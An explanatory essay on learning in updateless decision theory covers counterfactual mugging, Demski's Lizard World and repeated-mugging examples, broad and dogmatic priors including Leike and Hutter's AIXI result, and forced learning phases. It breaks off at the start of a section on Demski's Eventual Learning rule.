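# Learning in updateless decision theory: must an agent eventually ignore the links between possible worlds that its prior asserts?

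## How updateless decision theory chooses, and when it behaves as if it had updated

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a theory of rational choice in which an agent judges what to do by the beliefs it started with, even after it has learned more. Wei Dai proposed it in August 2009 in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and artificial intelligence. The theory handles puzzles in which somebody predicts the agent's behaviour and pays or withholds money accordingly. But if the agent's starting beliefs link its actions in the actual world to how well it does in another possible world, it will keep acting for the sake of that other world even after its observations have ruled it out, possibly forever. Abram Demski, a researcher in the theory of rational agents, described this difficulty in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) and asked whether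 an agent must eventually stop caring about such links in order to learn anything.

To understand why the question is hard, we need to know how UDT chooses and how often it makes the same choices as an ordinary agent that updates.

### Choosing by the prior

An agent's *prior* is the probabilities it holds before observing anything. A *branch* is one way the world might turn out, according to the prior. Before a coin toss there are two branches, heads and tails, and looking at the coin afterward rules one out. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to every observation the agent might make, such as "take the umbrella if the sky is grey, leave it if the sky is clear".

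In the textbook method described in *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* (2010), an agent combines its prior with the data to get a posterior (the revised probabilities), then picks the action with the highest expected utility under that posterior. Agents who decide like this are *updateful*. The two best-known decision theories, causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT), both work this way. CDT evaluates an action by what it would cause and EDT by what it would be evidence for, but both use the agent's current beliefs. UDT uses the prior instead. According to LessWrong's reference entry on *Updateless Decision Theory*, the best agent is the one whose policy has the highest expected utility under the prior.

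To explain how an action can matter in a branch where the agent never performs it, Dai treats the agent as a program. The program receives an input (everything the agent remembers and perceives) and returns an output (what the agent does). Every run of the program on the same input gives the same output, so a predictor who runs a copy of it to work out what the agent would do will get the answer the agent in fact gives. This requires no backward causation, because the decision and the prediction are two runs of one calculation. The agent chooses knowing that the result will appear in both.

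### One action at a time, or the whole policy

Dai's original theory now goes by the name UDT 1.0. It takes the observation the agent has just made and looks for the best response to it. Write P for the prior, E for expected values under the prior, u for utility, o for an observation and π for the agent's policy. Then UDT 1.0 is the rule

π(o) = the action a that maximises E(u | π(o) = a).

The condition "π(o) = a" means "my response to o is a", whether or not o has occurred. An updateful agent's rule differs only by adding the condition that o has occurred, so the agent maximises E(u | π(o) = a, and o has occurred).

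Picking responses one at a time can go wrong when the responses need to match. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) illustrates this with two buttons. An experimenter lets an agent press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the press, tells it that this is now the second time, and lets it press again. The agent knows throughout that it will get $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing for a mixture. It should press green twice. But a UDT 1.0 agent choosing its second press has to rely on some belief about the first. Suppose it treats the two presses as independent and gives a probability of q to the other one being green. Green is then worth 10q dollars and red is worth 5(1 − q) dollars, so it prefers green only if q is above one third. If it starts out with q below one third for both presses, it presses red both times, gets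 $5, and sees nothing to suggest that its belief was wrong.

The problem arises only because the two situations look different to the agent. If the experimenter hid that it was the second round, a single response would determine both presses, and UDT 1.0 would correctly choose the green button every time.

Dai fixed the problem in February 2010 with UDT 1.1, which chooses everything at once:

π = the policy ρ that maximises E(u | π = ρ).

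With two buttons and two rounds there are four policies, worth $10, $5, $0 and $0, and the agent picks the $10 policy. It doesn't need to predict what its other self will do, because it chooses both presses together. This method takes a lot of computation, since two actions and twenty possible observations already make more than a million policies. Demski and colleagues doubt that anyone could build a powerful agent that picks all its responses in one calculation. They are more hopeful about UDT 1.0 with added assumptions that rule out coordination failures like the one above.

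The choice between versions is not very important for the problem of learning. In the central example, the agent has a real choice at only one observation, so choosing an action is equivalent to choosing a policy.

### Counterfactual mugging

That example is from Vladimir Nesov's post *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, a reliable predictor that never lies, tells the agent that it tossed a fair coin which came up tails, and asks for $100. Omega adds that if the coin had come up heads, it would have given the agent $10,000, but only if it had predicted that the agent would pay the $100 on tails.

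| Policy | Result on tails | Result on heads | Expected value by the prior | Expected value after seeing tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | −$100 | +$10,000 | $4,950 | −$100 |
| Refuse when asked | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The figure of $4,950 is ½ × (−$100) + ½ × $10,000. An updateful agent that has seen tails gives heads a probability of zero, so its choice is between losing $100 and losing nothing. CDT and EDT both tell it to refuse. A UDT agent also knows the coin landed tails, but it pays because its calculation still gives each side a probability of ½. *Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010) describes two universes of equal weight that both depend on the decision, so learning which one the agent occupies doesn't change the sum.

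Nesov set up the game to rule out other reasons for paying. Omega will never come back, so the agent has no reputation to protect. The agent hadn't heard of the game before the toss, so it couldn't have signed a contract binding itself to pay. Nesov also stipulated that the coin is deterministic and lands tails in almost all the parallel worlds that some interpretations of quantum mechanics postulate, so the agent can't justify paying by pointing to copies of itself that collect the $10,000. Paying is now a sure loss of $100, and the only remaining reason to do it is that paying was the better policy before the toss.

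The case for paying rests on *dynamic consistency*, which holds when an agent's later choices are the ones its earlier self would have made for it. If somebody had described the game to the updateful agent in advance, it would have wanted to bind itself to pay, and would have spent money to do so. Once the coin lands tails, it no longer wants to pay. The UDT agent still makes the choice its earlier self would have wanted. Several of Nesov's first commenters immediately felt the case against paying, which is that the coin has already landed, so the payment only loses money and cannot raise the chance of getting $10,000.

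One of those commenters offered a more everyday version. A company is selling the last two tickets of a lottery for $100 each, and one of them is certain to win $10,000. You are out, so your neighbour Bob buys one on your behalf, and it loses. Most people would say you owe him $100, since the ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it. But others in the thread pointed out that Bob will still be your neighbour next week, and that he would presumably have given you the prize without first predicting whether you'd have covered a loss. Paying Bob feels decent partly because of these two features, which Nesov removed from his own version.

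Economists are used to seeing dynamic consistency and updating together. Ghirardato (2002), in *Revisiting Savage in a conditional world*, derived expected utility and Bayesian updating from a single set of axioms and proved results about how both relate to dynamic consistency. In an ordinary problem, what a person does in one state of the world doesn't change the payoffs in the others. In Omega's offer it does, so dynamic consistency and updating conflict.

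Omega needn't be a perfect predictor, and a moderately good judge of character could play its role. Dai modelled the same game as a short computer program and required only that choosing to pay make a prediction of payment more likely by a large enough margin. Paying costs $100 in half the cases. In the other half it gains $10,000 multiplied by the increase in the chance that Omega predicts payment, so any increase above one percentage point is enough.

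The prior used in this calculation also deserves suspicion. Omega begins by announcing that the coin has landed tails, yet the calculation starts from a prior that gives each side a probability of one half. In a note to *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, Demski observes that whoever applies UDT to the story has to construct this prior, working back from a description that begins after the toss to a set of beliefs from before it. This seems harmless for a coin, but an agent in the world already has a prior, and nobody has tailored it to the problem the agent will face. Demski regards the step of turning a problem into a sensible prior as very important, and says that the need to study it is one way of stating the main point of his essay.

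### When a choice stays inside its branch

All this may suggest that a UDT agent is deaf to evidence. In most situations it behaves exactly like an updateful one, and a single formula shows when. Take a set of observations of which exactly one will occur, and let φ stand for a supposition about what the agent does, such as "I pay if Omega asks". Then

E(u | φ) = Σₒ P(o | φ) × E(u | φ, o).

In words, the prior value of a choice is a sum over branches, and each branch contributes its probability multiplied by the utility the agent can expect there. Demski and colleagues use this decomposition to say when UDT acts updatefully. Suppose the agent has observed o₁ and is comparing two actions, a and b. If its choice at o₁ changes neither the probabilities of the branches nor the expected utility in any branch other than o₁, then all those other terms are the same for a as for b, and they cancel.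 What is left is

E(u | a) − E(u | b) = P(o₁) × [E(u | a, o₁) − E(u | b, o₁)].

The bracketed term is the comparison an updateful agent would make. UDT multiplies it by P(o₁), which is positive, so it cannot change which action is better. The agent therefore makes the same choice as an updateful agent, without updating. Demski and colleagues credit Dai with noticing such conditions in *Why (and why not) Bayesian Updating?* (2009).

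Dai's founding post already contained this idea, with an example. An urn holds five red and five white balls, which are drawn one by one. Before each draw, the agent states the probability that the next ball is red, and its score rewards accuracy. A Bayesian says one half at the start, four ninths after one red ball, and three eighths after two. Dai's agent doesn't update. It looks for the response to each possible history of draws that gives the best average score over every order in which the balls could come out. Its answer after two reds affects its score only in the orders that begin with two reds, so the problem splits into a separate one for each history. The best answer to each is the number of red balls left divided by the number of balls left. A Bayesian would give the same answer, so it would be hard to tell the two apart from the outside. In Dai's sample run, the last red ball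 comes out on the seventh draw, and from then on the agent puts the probability of red at zero.

The mugging fails the test because one of the outside terms depends on what the agent does on tails. The toss is fair whatever the agent does, so the probabilities stay at one half each, but the expected utility in the heads branch is $10,000 if the agent pays on tails and nothing if it refuses. This is a *cross-branch entanglement*, which means that, according to the prior, utility in one branch depends on what the agent does in another. The word "entanglement" is Demski's and has nothing to do with quantum physics.

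A choice can also matter beyond its own branch by changing how likely the branches are, as in deterrence. Suppose a country would lose 1,000 units in an attack and another 100 if it retaliated. Once attacked, an updateful agent won't retaliate, because that would only add to its losses. If potential attackers can foresee this and attack with a probability of one half, the country expects to lose 500 units. If a policy of retaliation would cut that probability to one in a hundred, the expected loss would fall to 11. A UDT agent therefore retaliates if attacked, because its known readiness to do so prevents attacks in other branches. Demski and colleagues mention mutually assured destruction as a strategy to which CDT and EDT agents cannot credibly commit as long as retaliating would leave them any worse off.

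An entanglement affects a UDT agent's behaviour only if its expected value under the prior is large enough. If Omega's coin had less than a 1 in 101 chance of landing heads, the prospect of $10,000 on heads would no longer cover the $100 on tails, and a UDT agent would refuse to pay, just as an updateful one does. The agent always uses the prior's probabilities in this calculation, so an entanglement that was large enough to decide the choice at the start still decides it after the agent has seen the coin.

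### A mugging with evidence

So UDT can use some of what an agent has observed while setting the rest aside. *Understanding Trust* describes a variation of the game in which it does both. The stakes are lower, $10 to pay and $100 to receive, and the coin is biased. The agent is told only that every possible bias was equally likely. Before the official toss, the agent watches Omega flip the coin a few times. If the official toss lands on the paying side (heads in that paper), Omega asks for $10. If it lands on the other side, Omega may give the agent $100, depending on its prediction.

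The agent's best choice depends on what Omega predicts. In one version, Omega predicts what the agent would do after seeing the same flips it actually saw. Let p be the probability of the paying side, as estimated from those flips. Being willing to pay is then worth −10p + 100(1 − p), which is positive if p is below 10/11. The agent should therefore learn from the flips and refuse to pay if p is above 10/11.

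With a uniform prior over biases, the estimated probability of the paying side after n flips, k of which landed on that side, is (k + 1)/(n + 2). If nine of ten flips land on the paying side, the estimate is 10/12, paying has an expected value of about $8.33, and the agent pays. If all ten do, the estimate is 11/12, paying has an expected value of about −$0.83, and the agent refuses. In effect, the agent has updated on the demonstration flips but not on the official toss. A fully updateful agent would refuse in both cases, having seen how the official toss landed.

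In the other version, Omega considers how the agent would behave after every run of demonstration flips it might have seen. Omega gives the $100 with probability X, the overall probability that the agent pays when asked. Averaged over all possible biases, the coin is fair, so the paying side comes up half the time. The agent expects to lose ½ × 10X and gain ½ × 100X, for a net gain of 45X. This is greatest when X is 1, which requires the agent to pay whatever it has seen. It should therefore pay even after ten flips out of ten land on the paying side. Refusing after that run would lower its chance of getting the $100 in every branch where the official toss goes the other way, including those where the demonstration looked quite different.

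With the same prior and after the same ten flips, the agent refuses to pay in the first game and pays in the second. Demski and colleagues conclude that UDT 1.1 behaves as if it had updated on a piece of information exactly when Omega's counterfactual reasoning updates on it. In terms of the decomposition, the first Omega leaves the agent's responses to different demonstrations independent of one another, and the second links them all.

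A UDT agent is therefore generally willing to act on evidence, and the theory's name is a little misleading. A commenter on Nesov's post explained this early on, in reply to someone who had brought up "No-mega", a rival predictor who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have *refused* Omega. The commenter said that an updateless agent may act differently in different circumstances, doing in each what its past self would have committed it to do. If the agent knew beforehand that it would meet one predictor or the other, paying Omega would be the better policy only if No-mega's probability were below about one third, at Nesov's stakes. A UDT agent still decides by that earlier probability after it has met Omega and knows for certain which predictor it is dealing with.

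This matters little when only a single $100 is at stake. Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* includes an imaginary critic who makes the most reasonable case for UDT, which is that the agent departs from the best action within its own branch only when it has a good reason. The formula supports this if a good reason means a large enough term elsewhere in the sum. Demski and the critic disagree about entanglements that are large and never expire, as when Omega returns every week forever to collect on the same coin toss. The prior can then outweigh anything the agent observes, at every decision it makes.

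## How a prior can stop an agent from acting on what it has learned

*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* opens with a case in which Omega keeps returning to a UDT agent. The first week goes as in Nesov's story, and the agent pays its $100. A week later Omega makes the same request, explaining that the deal still depends on last week's toss. In the third week the agent asks how long this will go on, and Omega says forever. Omega adds that it would also have come every week if the coin had landed heads. On each visit, it would have given the agent $10,000 if it predicted that the agent would have paid on tails.

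### One coin and a payment every week

Demski assumes that every dollar is worth as much to the agent as the one before, and that the agent can afford $100 a week. He also assumes that the agent discounts the future, because otherwise an endless series of payments would have no definite total. The discount factor δ is a number slightly below 1 by which the agent multiplies the value of money for each week it has to wait.

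A policy in this game says in which weeks the agent pays on tails. If it pays in week t, counting the first week as week 0, that adds

δᵗ × $4,950

to the policy's value under the prior, which is the value of a single mugging discounted by t weeks. The value of the whole policy is the sum of these terms over all the weeks in which the agent pays. Every term is positive and no week's term depends on what the agent does in another week, so dropping a payment always makes the policy worse. UDT therefore pays every week, forever. Refusing forever is worth nothing, and the policies that pay in some weeks and refuse in others fall in between.

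With a discount factor of 0.999, for example, paying forever is worth $4.95 million before the toss. Paying for a hundred weeks and then stopping is worth about $471,000, so an agent that does this gives up roughly nine tenths of the value. Nothing it sees in the meantime can change this ranking, because it learns how the coin landed in the first week and learns nothing more about the coin on later visits.

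By the hundredth week the agent has paid $10,000 and received nothing. Demski expects many readers to be happy to pay at first, while the heads branch still feels like a real possibility, but to feel like fools by week one hundred. For anyone who would still be happy to pay, he suggests replacing the coin with a digit of π.

Several readers were not persuaded. One thought the deal would still be a good bet even over another fifty years of life. At one visit a week, that means 2,600 payments, with even odds of losing $260,000 on tails or gaining $26 million on heads. This reader's only reservation was about trusting someone who doesn't mention the later payments at the outset. The reader also pointed out that ordinary bets have a similar structure, since each party agrees to pay on one outcome in exchange for being paid on the other. If nobody can enforce the bet, the loser faces much the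 same choice as the person Omega asks to pay.

Another commenter compared the story to a single mugging in which Omega shows up once and asks for a recurring payment. The arithmetic supports this: at a discount factor of 0.999, an endless $100 a week is worth $100,000 today and an endless $10,000 a week is worth $10 million, so the repeated game is the original one at a thousand times the stakes. This calculation gives someone who accepts the original deal no reason to refuse the repeated one. Wei Dai also wrote that UDT's behaviour in the repeated game seemed fine to him.

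Repetition normally makes paying easier to accept, as a commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* had remarked. If Omega tossed a new coin each week, an agent that always pays would receive $10,000 in about half the weeks and gain about $4,950 a week on average in its actual branch. Demski's version instead uses one coin throughout, so the agent only loses money in its own branch, and all the gains are in a branch it knows to be unreal.

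That is uncomfortable, but it isn't obviously a failure to learn. The agent knows everything relevant about its situation, and its prior was accurate, since the coin really was fair. Someone who accepts the argument for paying once can reasonably say that Demski has only made the cost of a good policy more vivid. Demski more or less conceded this in the discussion under his essay, saying that the repeated mugging conveys the intuition only to people who already have it and that his second example was more persuasive. In that example, the prior contains something much more dubious than a fair coin.

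### Lizard World

When people say that "UDT accepts counterfactual muggings", they usually take the agent's prior straight from the story, as if the agent came into existence with exactly those beliefs and met Omega right away. Demski offers a more realistic reading, which needs three assumptions:

- (a) The agent has existed for some time and has learned a fair amount about the world.
- (b) It has gathered enough evidence to be highly confident that it now faces the problem in the story.
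- (c) Nothing else in its prior would sway its decision in that situation.

The first two assumptions are about learning, which is why people who tell such stories like to add some history, such as that Omega has been doing this for years, that the cases are well documented, and that nobody has ever caught it in an error. This is enough for an updateful agent, because once it's confident about the situation, it decides on that basis. A UDT agent can be just as confident and still decide by its prior, so it also needs (c), which Demski thinks is not very plausible.

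His counterexample is Lizard World, a place where the agent might have ended up instead of Earth. Its inhabitants value updateful behaviour for its own sake. They give a large reward to any agent whose policy agrees with updateful decision theory, including for situations that arise only on Earth. (They make an exception for their own offer, which is a kind of counterfactual mugging because it rewards the agent in one branch for what it would do in another.) An updateful agent refuses to pay Omega, so a UDT agent that wants the lizards' reward must refuse too.

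Let e be the prior probability of Lizard World and R the reward, and suppose for now that an agent on Earth is certain to be in Omega's game.

| Policy on Earth | Value if the agent is on Earth | Value if the agent is in Lizard World | Value under the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | $4,950 | $0 | (1 − e) × $4,950 |
| Refuse when asked | $0 | R | e × R |

UDT refuses to pay when eR is greater than (1 − e) × $4,950. Demski gives Lizard World a probability of one half, so any reward above $4,950 is enough. A much smaller probability is also enough if the reward is large. If e is one in a million and R is $10 billion, refusing is worth $10,000 and paying is worth just under $4,950, so the agent refuses.

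Suppose the agent has spent forty years on Earth, where it has studied geography and met thousands of people, none of them lizards. Its updated probability of being in Lizard World might be one in a trillion trillion, or exactly zero. This doesn't affect the calculation, because e is the probability from before the agent had observed anything, which is still one in a million. The Lizard World branch doesn't cancel in the sum over branches that shows when UDT acts updatefully, because the reward there depends on what the agent does on Earth.

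An ordinary updateful agent would also refuse on Earth, so the UDT agent looks as if it had updated, but it refuses because the lizards like updatefulness. With different tastes, the lizards could make it do almost anything. Suppose they reward agents for never using an umbrella on Earth. A UDT agent with the same prior would then never use one, as long as avoiding a lifetime of getting wet was worth less than $10,000 to it. It would go without even when it knew that it was raining, that an umbrella would keep it dry, and that there were no lizards. An updateful agent would open the umbrella, and so would a UDT agent whose prior had never included the lizards. Demski describes the agent as obeying "random imperatives from imaginary Lizards". He also worries about hypotheses on which the agent's own values concern what happens in other worlds, since these create similar links.

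In the original version, we would presumably want an agent that has learned that it is on Earth but still treats the coin as undecided. Such an agent would ignore the lizards and pay Omega. Plain UDT cannot make this distinction, because it treats both facts the same way. Demski's rule of Eventual Learning is an attempt to make the distinction by having the agent update late.

### Why a broad prior makes this worse

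If an agent's prior leaves the lizards out, the agent can never come to believe in them, whatever it observes, because a hypothesis that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero. An agent that is going to find out what kind of world it lives in therefore has to start with a *broad prior*, one that gives some probability to a very wide range of worlds, including strange ones. The standard example is Solomonoff's prior, which covers every hypothesis that a computer program can express and gives shorter programs more weight, with each additional binary digit roughly halving the weight. Demski complains that agents need such priors to learn, but that the same priors contain the hypotheses that stop a UDT agent from acting on what it has learned.

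The lizard world can change the agent's choice even if its weight is very small, because Omega's game is improbable too. A world of lizards with opinions on decision theory is complicated, and its weight under Solomonoff's prior is surely less than one in a million, which corresponds to a description of only about twenty binary digits. But Omega's game is complicated as well. The calculation above assumed that life on Earth leads to Omega's offer for certain, and no broad prior would assign that probability. If the prior gives probability q to the agent's ending up in the game, paying is worth only q × $4,950, and the agent refuses when eR is greater than that.

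Suppose that e is one in a trillion. If Omega's game is certain, the lizards would have to offer almost $5 quadrillion to change the agent's behaviour. If the prior gives the game a probability of one in a billion, $4.95 million is enough. The agent's behaviour therefore depends on how probable the strange world is compared with the situation the agent is in, and an uninformed prior makes most of the situations an agent will encounter extremely improbable. The more improbable the situation, the more easily some other part of the prior can determine what the agent does there.

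### Whether opposite worlds cancel out

A commenter on Demski's essay replied that a prior that gives some probability to Lizard World also gives some to Anti-Lizard World, where the inhabitants punish whatever the lizards reward. The lizards can systematically affect the agent's behaviour only if the prior gives one world more weight than the other.

People had been arguing about opposing predictors since the first discussion of counterfactual mugging, under Nesov's post. A commenter there named Caspian invented No-mega, who pays those who would refuse Omega. Caspian explained that a being that rewards one disposition could exist just as easily as one that rewards the opposite, so the best commitment depends on which you expect to meet. A much later commenter added "MetaOmega", who pays only people No-mega wouldn't pay. The thread therefore already contained an entanglement that reverses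 UDT's usual answer, and the suggestion that such entanglements come in opposing pairs. Demski added the connection with learning, which is that the agent needs a broad prior, and a broad prior includes such beings even if nobody has mentioned them.

The worry came up again in *Does UDT really get counter-factually mugged*, an exchange on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research. The original poster was surprised that so many people said UDT pays Omega without specifying what else was in the prior. One commenter agreed that the answer depends on this, but argued that a realistic agent would have something like a universal prior (such as Solomonoff's) and would pay because muggers are more likely to exist than anti-muggers. Others have argued for this imbalance on the grounds that No-mega's behaviour refers to Omega's offer, so a full description of No-mega must include a description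 of that offer plus something more. If the additional part takes a hundred bits, No-mega gets only 1/2¹⁰⁰ of Omega's weight.

That argument works quite well against No-mega, but it doesn't obviously work against the lizards. The lizards respond to the agent's general way of making decisions, so a description of them needn't include Omega. If the argument shows anything about opposing worlds in general, it shows that their weights needn't be equal, which counts against the idea that they cancel.

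A second reply in the exchange was that thought experiments are meant to test particular features of a decision theory. On this view, the story makes Omega trustworthy so that the agent will disregard other possibilities, and if anti-muggers still affect the agent's decision, we should change the story. This is a sensible way to run a thought experiment, but it is the same as Demski's assumption (c), and an agent making decisions in the world can't rule out other possibilities by stipulation.

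Demski accepted part of the objection about cancellation. He agreed that he had overstated his case by writing that a UDT agent with a broad prior will probably not learn. But he doubted that everything would cancel. He instead claimed only that, unless someone designs the broad prior with this problem in mind, there will probably be many situations in which other possibilities influence the agent's actions more than its knowledge of its own branch does.

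The larger the rewards, the more closely the probabilities of opposite worlds have to match. In the example with a one-in-a-million Lizard World and a $10 billion reward, refusing was worth $10,000. An Anti-Lizard World that is half as probable and offers the same amount to agents that pay Omega would add $5,000 to the value of paying. That brings the total to just under $9,950, so the agent still refuses. If the Anti-Lizard World is slightly more probable than that, the agent pays, so a rough balance is enough at these stakes. But if both rewards are $10 trillion, each world contributes millions of dollars to the sum, and the two probabilities have to agree to within about one part in two thousand for Omega's $4,950 to determine the decision. The balance would also have to hold separately for every decision the agent faces, since the worlds that reward choices about muggings may be unrelated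 to those that reward choices about umbrellas. Nobody has shown whether a natural broad prior has this kind of symmetry, so Demski's weaker claim remains a judgement about what such priors are probably like.

### Limits on rewards and on computing power

The lizards in these examples influence the agent through enormous rewards, which suggests capping its utility. If nothing could be worth more than $1 billion to the agent, a one-in-a-million Lizard World would add at most $1,000 to the value of refusing, and the agent would pay Omega.

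Demski thinks that a limit on utility helps somewhat. Lizards who care specifically about behaviour on Earth take longer to describe, because the description has to single out Earth. Lizards who reward the same behaviour in a huge number of worlds avoid this problem, but with a limit on utility they would have to spread a finite reward over all those worlds, so Earth's share would be small. He considers this about as reassuring as a lower prior probability. But he also thinks the lizards could get around it by giving the whole reward only to agents that reject muggings in *every* other world, so that all of it depends on what the agent does on Earth as well as everywhere else.

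A limit also doesn't help with strange worlds that are fairly probable to begin with. At a prior probability of one in a thousand, a billion-dollar reward still adds $1 million to an action's expected value. Most decisions involve much less than $4,950, so very little is needed to outweigh them. A limit low enough to keep every strange world from outweighing any small decision would also make the agent indifferent between many outcomes that we'd want it to tell apart.

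Another commenter argued that an agent with limited computing power should focus on the many worlds that are both more probable than Lizard World and easier to reason about. For the same reason, lizards with resources like ours probably won't bother to work out what we do. If they have vastly more, we can't analyse their world well enough to respond to their incentives, so they have no reason to offer any. On this view, only a narrow range of worlds has any real influence on updateless decisions, and humanity can solve its problems on Earth before it considers the lizards.

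This seems right as practical advice, and it fairly describes how sensible people treat such possibilities, but it is less convincing as a defence of UDT. The agent can't always claim that the calculation is too hard, because working out what the one-in-a-million lizards want took one line of arithmetic. The argument about incentives depends on the lizards being rational bargainers who reward only what they can profitably influence, while Demski's lizards reward updatefulness because they like it. And an agent that ignores a world to which its prior gives decisive weight is no longer choosing the best policy under that prior. Perhaps it should ignore some such worlds, but then it needs a principle for choosing which ones, and UDT doesn't currently provide one.

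### Gods that an ordinary agent would obey

Wei Dai objected that the problem in Lizard World isn't special to UDT. An ordinary Bayesian might have a prior that gives a high probability to a god who never interferes in the world but rewards people after death for not eating apples. This agent will never eat an apple. Dai asked how that differs in principle from refusing to pay Omega for the sake of the lizards, and why a reasonable prior, which would give such gods a low probability, wouldn't solve both problems.

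Demski agreed this was an important point. He called Dai's case the heaven and hell problem, and said UDT suffers from it in addition to the lizard problem, which he considered harder to deal with. An updateful agent has several protections against imagined gods. Each hypothesis assigns probabilities to observations, so evidence can make the hypothesis more or less likely. A prior that favours simple hypotheses will mostly either give elaborate gods little weight or make them depend on evidence in a sensible way. Someone training the agent can also give it direct feedback on its estimates of how good outcomes are.

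He argued that none of this stops the lizards from influencing the agent's decisions. Evidence can show that the agent isn't in Lizard World, but UDT uses only the prior probability, which the evidence doesn't affect. For the same reason, feedback on the agent's estimates doesn't reduce the lizards' weight in its decisions. Simplicity doesn't clearly help either, since lizards who reward a general style of decision-making in many worlds needn't be especially complicated.

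The reply is good but doesn't fully answer Dai's example. Dai chose a god who never interferes, so nothing the agent observes during its life is evidence against the god. The first protection therefore doesn't help, which leaves simplicity and feedback. The difference between the two theories is clearer with a god who does leave traces. Suppose the agent makes twenty independent observations, each of which would be half as likely if the god existed. Together they lower the odds that the god exists by a factor of about a million. An updateful agent that had been avoiding apples may well start eating them then. Even twenty thousand observations of the same strength against Lizard World would not change the UDT agent's choice.

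So an updateful agent is vulnerable to strange hypotheses that it hasn't been able to refute, while a UDT agent is vulnerable both to those and to the ones it has refuted. Dai's suggestion of a better prior could help in both cases, but UDT requires much more of the prior. An updateful agent's prior can be somewhat wrong about many things as long as evidence corrects it in time, whereas a UDT agent's prior has to be right from the start about how much every other world should matter to every decision.

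### A proven case of an agent that never finds out

AIXI, an idealised updateful agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined in 2000, can go badly wrong in this way. It is a Bayesian with a *universal* prior, which gives positive weight to every computable environment, and it takes the action with the highest expected discounted reward according to its updated beliefs. It requires unlimited computation, so nobody could build it, but theorists have used it as a standard of ideal behaviour. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that AIXI behaves absurdly under some universal priors.

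Leike and Hutter construct a prior around an arbitrary computable policy, such as printing "I am stupid" at every step (Dai's example, from a discussion of the result). The prior gives a weight of ½ to an environment that behaves like an ordinary one as long as the agent follows the policy. If the agent ever does anything else, it goes to what they call hell, where the reward is 0 forever. The prior also gives a weight of ε/2 to an ordinary universal prior, where ε is a small number. The combination still gives every computable environment some weight, so it counts as universal.

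As long as the agent follows the policy, the hell environment and the ordinary prior predict exactly the same observations. No evidence can then favour one over the other, and their relative weights stay at 1 to ε. Rewards in this setting always lie between 0 and 1. If the agent deviates from the policy, it can expect at most

[1/(1 + ε)] × 0 + [ε/(1 + ε)] × 1,

which is less than ε. It therefore sticks to the policy for as long as the policy's expected future reward is above ε. With ε at 0.01, the agent is about 99 percent sure that deviating leads to hell. It will settle for an expected reward barely above 0.01 even if a reward of 1 is there for the taking, and it will never find out, because finding out would mean deviating.

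Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior, since fear of hell keeps the agent faithful to an arbitrary ideology. Their results are a reason not to assume that a prior is safe just because it is broad. If an agent only has to *predict* a sequence of data, the choice among universal priors hardly matters, because it changes the number of mistakes by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter show that an agent that also has to *act* has no such guarantee. AIXI learns to predict the rewards of the actions it takes, but it may not learn to predict the rewards of the actions it avoids.

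The theorem also bears on the objections to Lizard World. All rewards in the theorem's construction lie between 0 and 1, so limiting utility doesn't protect an agent from a strange world with a large weight. Ignoring very small probabilities doesn't help either, because hell's probability in this construction isn't small, as somebody pointed out in *Versions of AIXI can be arbitrarily stupid*, a LessWrong discussion of the result. But it isn't small only because Leike and Hutter deliberately built the prior that way. Several people in the discussion suspected, without proof, that an ordinary programming language would yield a prior without the defect. Demski's position is similar but weaker, because Leike and Hutter proved that terrible universal priors exist, while Demski's case that an ordinary broad prior would contain influential lizards rests on plausibility.

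Dai remarked in the same discussion that one could probably construct similar examples for UDT, and concluded that being universal isn't enough to make a prior good for decisions. Such examples can be built, and they don't need Leike and Hutter's trick. The dogmatic AIXI agent fails to gather evidence. It never makes the observation that would refute hell, but if something forced it to deviate once and it survived, it would update and no longer be stuck. The UDT agent in Lizard World has already made every observation it needs. Leike and Hutter mention improving AIXI by making it explore more or by making it optimistic about what it hasn't tried. Neither change would help the UDT agent, because exploring only produces more evidence.

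### Forcing the agent to learn

Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher in the mathematical theory of learning agents, argued in the AIXI discussion that it was a mistake to look for the one correct prior, because none exists. She instead proposed a phase of pure learning, in which a human operator would override the agent's choices and make it try many different actions. The agent would then discover that deviating from the silly policy doesn't lead to hell. If the phase lasted long enough, agents with different universal priors should end up with the same beliefs. Kosoy granted that this would take extremely long with a ridiculous prior, so the prior would still have to fall within some loosely defined range of good ones.

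Dai asked how the operator would know when the agent had explored enough. The agent's prior might give a large weight to a universe like ours except that wonderful things happen if somebody blows up the sun. No reasonable training would include that experiment, so the agent would leave the learning phase still giving that universe a large weight. In his view, an agent with a good prior would explore sensibly without being forced to, and one with a bad prior could still cause a disaster after the learning phase. The phase would be useful for priors in between, which start out bad but reliably become good after enough forced exploration. As far as Dai knew, nobody had proposed such a prior. Kosoy answered that even with the right prior written down as a formula, an agent with limited computing power couldn't work out all the prior's consequences at once, so it would start from a rough approximation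 and still need time to learn.

Another participant hoped for a minimum rate of exploration that any agent should maintain. Dai didn't think this rate could be independent of the prior. An agent certain to try everything eventually would also try things that kill it. For example, two theories of physics might fit all the data so far, and the experiment that would separate them might destroy the universe if the first is true. Whether the agent should run the experiment has to depend on how probable the first theory is.

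A learning phase would solve part of the problem for AIXI, but would leave the hypotheses that are too dangerous to test. It wouldn't help a UDT agent that keeps its original prior. Even if the operator showed the agent every corner of the Earth, it would still give the lizards a probability of one in a million when making decisions. The phase would help only if the agent's beliefs at the end of it *replaced* the original prior in later decisions. Kosoy had suggested something similar for an updateless agent about a year before the discussion, without a proof that it would perform well. During its early growth, the agent would operate in a mode with guarantees like those of frequentist statistics, which don't depend on having the right prior. Only later would it switch to maximising expected utility under its beliefs.

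For UDT, Dai's question about when to stop becomes a question about which facts the replacement prior should include. If the agent replaces its prior before it learns that it's on Earth, the new prior will still include the lizards. If it waits until after Omega has shown it the coin, it will also have updated on tails, and it will refuse to pay, for the same reason that CDT and EDT do.

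## First remedy: let old entanglements lapse by updating late

*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* describes a rule that Demski calls Eventual Learning. For as long as the agent exists, it keeps replacing its prior with beliefs that are somewhat out of date, so it doesn't have to choose a single moment for the replacement.

### How the rule works

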